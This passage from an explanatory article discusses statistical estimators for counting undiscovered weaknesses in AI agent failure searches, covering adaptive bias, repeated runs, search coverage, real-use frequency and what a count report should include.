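In Huang and colleagues' data, the estimated chance that the next failure starts a new group ranges from 29% to 53%, depending on the margin and on how many failures were grouped, which is unclear. At a margin of 0.02, 361 groups contain only one failure, so the chance is 29% if all 1,244 failures were grouped and 39% if 933 were. At a margin of 0.05, about 494 groups contain only one failure, and the chance is 40% or 53%. It is also uncertain whether the estimator suits this kind of search. The paper does not report how many groups contain exactly two failures, so readers cannot calculate Chao1 from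 it.

### How concentrated the failures are

A large number of groups does not mean that the failures are spread evenly among them. The *inverse Simpson index*, another measure from ecology, converts group sizes into an equivalent number of equally common groups:

$$D = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}$$

Here pᵢ is the share of failures in group i, and the sum is the chance that two failures drawn at random come from the same group. With groups of 800, 50, 50, 50 and 50 failures, the sum is 0.8² + 4 × 0.05² = 0.65, so the index is 1/0.65, or about 1.5. The five groups are as concentrated as one and a half groups of equal size. For the nine bugs in cxxfilt, the index is about 2.6.

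The index helps a team judge what share of its failures one repair might remove. It doesn't account for weaknesses that the search has missed, and rare ones barely affect it. Splitting one of the groups of 50 into two groups of 25 leaves the index at 1.5, but wrongly splitting the group of 800 in half doubles it to 3. The index is therefore robust to false singletons and sensitive to errors in the largest groups, the opposite of Good–Turing and Chao1.

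### Searches that follow up their own finds

Good–Turing and Chao1 work only if the chance of triggering each weakness stays roughly the same throughout the search, as it does when a tester draws tasks at random from a fixed source. But AFL keeps any input that reached something new and makes further variations of it, so nearby behaviour becomes more likely. Böhme calls the resulting error *adaptive bias*.

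His week-long run on libjpeg-turbo is an example. Just before the sixth hour, the number of paths seemed to be levelling off at about 3,000. Then AFL reached new parts of the program and the number rose sharply, to 5,392 by the end of the week. An estimate from the sixth hour would have been more than 2,000 paths too low.

Böhme argued that this bias shrinks as discoveries become rarer. His estimate of the share of paths already found was accurate after 24 hours, by which time AFL had run 125 million inputs. However, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) report in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* that estimators made for searches that do not adapt substantially underestimate the remaining risk in searches that do, because the probability of finding a particular error rises during an adaptive search. They propose new estimators for this case. An agent search has only hundreds or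 thousands of runs, so the bias has little time to fade.

Huang and colleagues' search adapts even more openly, since up to three quarters of the tasks it builds can be siblings that follow up earlier failures. Each sibling that reproduces an error adds a failure that probably belongs in an existing group. In the example with 120 groups, if the search followed up 30 of the 60 singletons and each error appeared once more, those 30 groups would no longer be singletons.

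| | Before follow-up | After follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 1,000 | 1,030 |
| Groups | 120 | 120 |
| Singletons | 60 | 30 |
| Pairs | 20 | 50 |
| Chance that the next failure is new (Good–Turing) | 6% | 2.9% |
| Estimated total (Chao1) | 210 | 129 |

The estimated total drops by 81 even though the follow-up explored nothing new. A team that trusted the second column might stop testing while most of the unseen weaknesses remain.

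A search that avoids repeats has the opposite effect. Böhme warns that his framework does not apply to tools that take a new path with every input, because every find is then a singleton. A search that rewards distance from earlier failures, like the diversity-seeking variant that Sorokin and colleagues tested, has a weaker form of the same problem, so estimates based on it would tend to be too high.

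In principle, a team could correct for uneven sampling by weighting each failure by one divided by the probability that the search would find it. A failure that the search was ten times more likely to find would then count a tenth as much. This requires knowing the probabilities, which a language model that invents the next task from the last failure does not provide.

For agents, it is simpler to keep a separate random sample. Before the guided search begins, the team draws tasks at random from a fixed description of the agent's work, runs them, and adds no follow-up runs to the sample. If 400 such tasks produce 80 failures and 20 of those are singletons, the estimated chance that the next failure in the sample comes from a new weakness is 25%. The guided search can then look for as many weaknesses as possible, because the team leaves its failures out of the estimate.

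### Repeated runs of one task

Repeated runs cause a similar problem even without follow-up, because two failures from two runs of the same task are weaker evidence that a weakness is common than two failures from different tasks.

Böhme's framework includes a version for this situation, in which the task is the unit of sampling and one task can reveal several weaknesses. The formula, called *Chao2*, has the same form as Chao1, but it replaces singletons with groups that appear in only one task and pairs with groups that appear in exactly two. Suppose 10 of the 20 pairs in the example came from two runs of the same task. Then 70 groups appear in one task and 10 appear in two, so the estimate is 120 + 70² / (2 × 10) = 365 instead of 210. The original estimate was much lower because it counted ten repeats within a single task as independent rediscoveries, which made the search look closer to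 finished than it was.

### The estimate covers only what the search can reach

Even an unbiased estimate covers only the tasks that the search could have produced. Böhme compares this to a global survey of rain forests that skips Madagascar and so misses the many species that live nowhere else. A tester who never gives the agent a calendar tool will not see its calendar errors, and the number of singletons will not reflect them.

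Huang and colleagues' search could reach only a small range of situations. For 16 of the configurations, they list how many groups came from each of 13 starting tasks, and five tasks account for about 94% of the total. One, a banking-support conversation, accounts for 162 groups. They attribute its large share to the long workflow, which gives an agent many chances to go wrong. An estimate from these failures would mostly concern weaknesses that show up in variations of those five tasks.

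### Frequency in a search and frequency in use

Group sizes reflect how often the search created each trigger, so they do not show how often customers will encounter each weakness. Böhme notes that a fuzzer can sample inputs the way real users produce them, and its findings then apply to ordinary use. A search for failures normally concentrates on rare and awkward conditions instead, because it finds the most failures there.

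A team can correct for this if it knows how often each trigger occurs in real requests. The next table compares two invented weaknesses.

| | Weakness A | Weakness B |
|---|---|---|
| Tests that contained the trigger | 2,000 | 500 |
| Failures in those tests | 800 | 50 |
| Failure rate when the trigger is present | 40% | 10% |
| Share of real requests that contain the trigger | 0.01% | 5% |
| Expected failures per 100,000 real requests | 4 | 500 |

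Weakness A caused 16 times as many failures as weakness B in the search, but B would cause 125 times as many as A in use. The agent's logs can supply the fourth row if the trigger leaves a recognisable mark there, such as an error message. Otherwise, someone has to read a random sample of requests, and a trigger that occurs in 0.01% of requests will probably not appear in the sample.

To estimate harm, the team has to multiply the expected number of failures of each type by the damage per failure, which neither the search nor the logs provide. If each type A failure loses a customer's savings and each type B failure delays an email, the four type A failures may matter more than the 500 type B failures.

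### What to report with a count

Readers can compare a count of weaknesses with another count, or check it later, only if the report includes five facts about how the team produced the count. The table lists these facts and gives them for Huang and colleagues' 565 groups.

| Fact | Why it matters | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion for calling two failures the same | Grouping by symptom, trigger or fix gives different counts | Similar explanation of the cause, with a judge for unclear pairs |
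| Settings, and how many failures entered | A margin of 0.05 instead of 0.02 adds 94 groups | Margin 0.02; either 933 or 1,244 failures |
| Singletons | They may be rare weaknesses or splitting errors | 361 |
| Groups confirmed by a fix | Only these have passed a test of a shared cause | None; in 33 groups, the error recurred in sibling tasks |
| Search budget | More searching finds more groups | 22 searches, 347 environments, normally three runs each |

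Besides the number of runs, the search budget should include the starting tasks and the share of runs that followed up earlier failures, because both affect which weaknesses the search could find. For example, five tasks accounted for 94% of the groups.

For the invented collection of 1,000 failures, such a report might read:

The 1,000 repeating failures came from 3,000 runs of 600 tasks, 400 chosen at random and 200 chosen to follow up earlier failures. We grouped failures that we expected one correction to fix, which gave 120 groups, 60 of them containing a single failure. Other grouping margins that fitted our confirmed fixes gave 105 to 140 groups. We tested fixes on 25 of the larger groups and found that those 25 groups represent 18 weaknesses.
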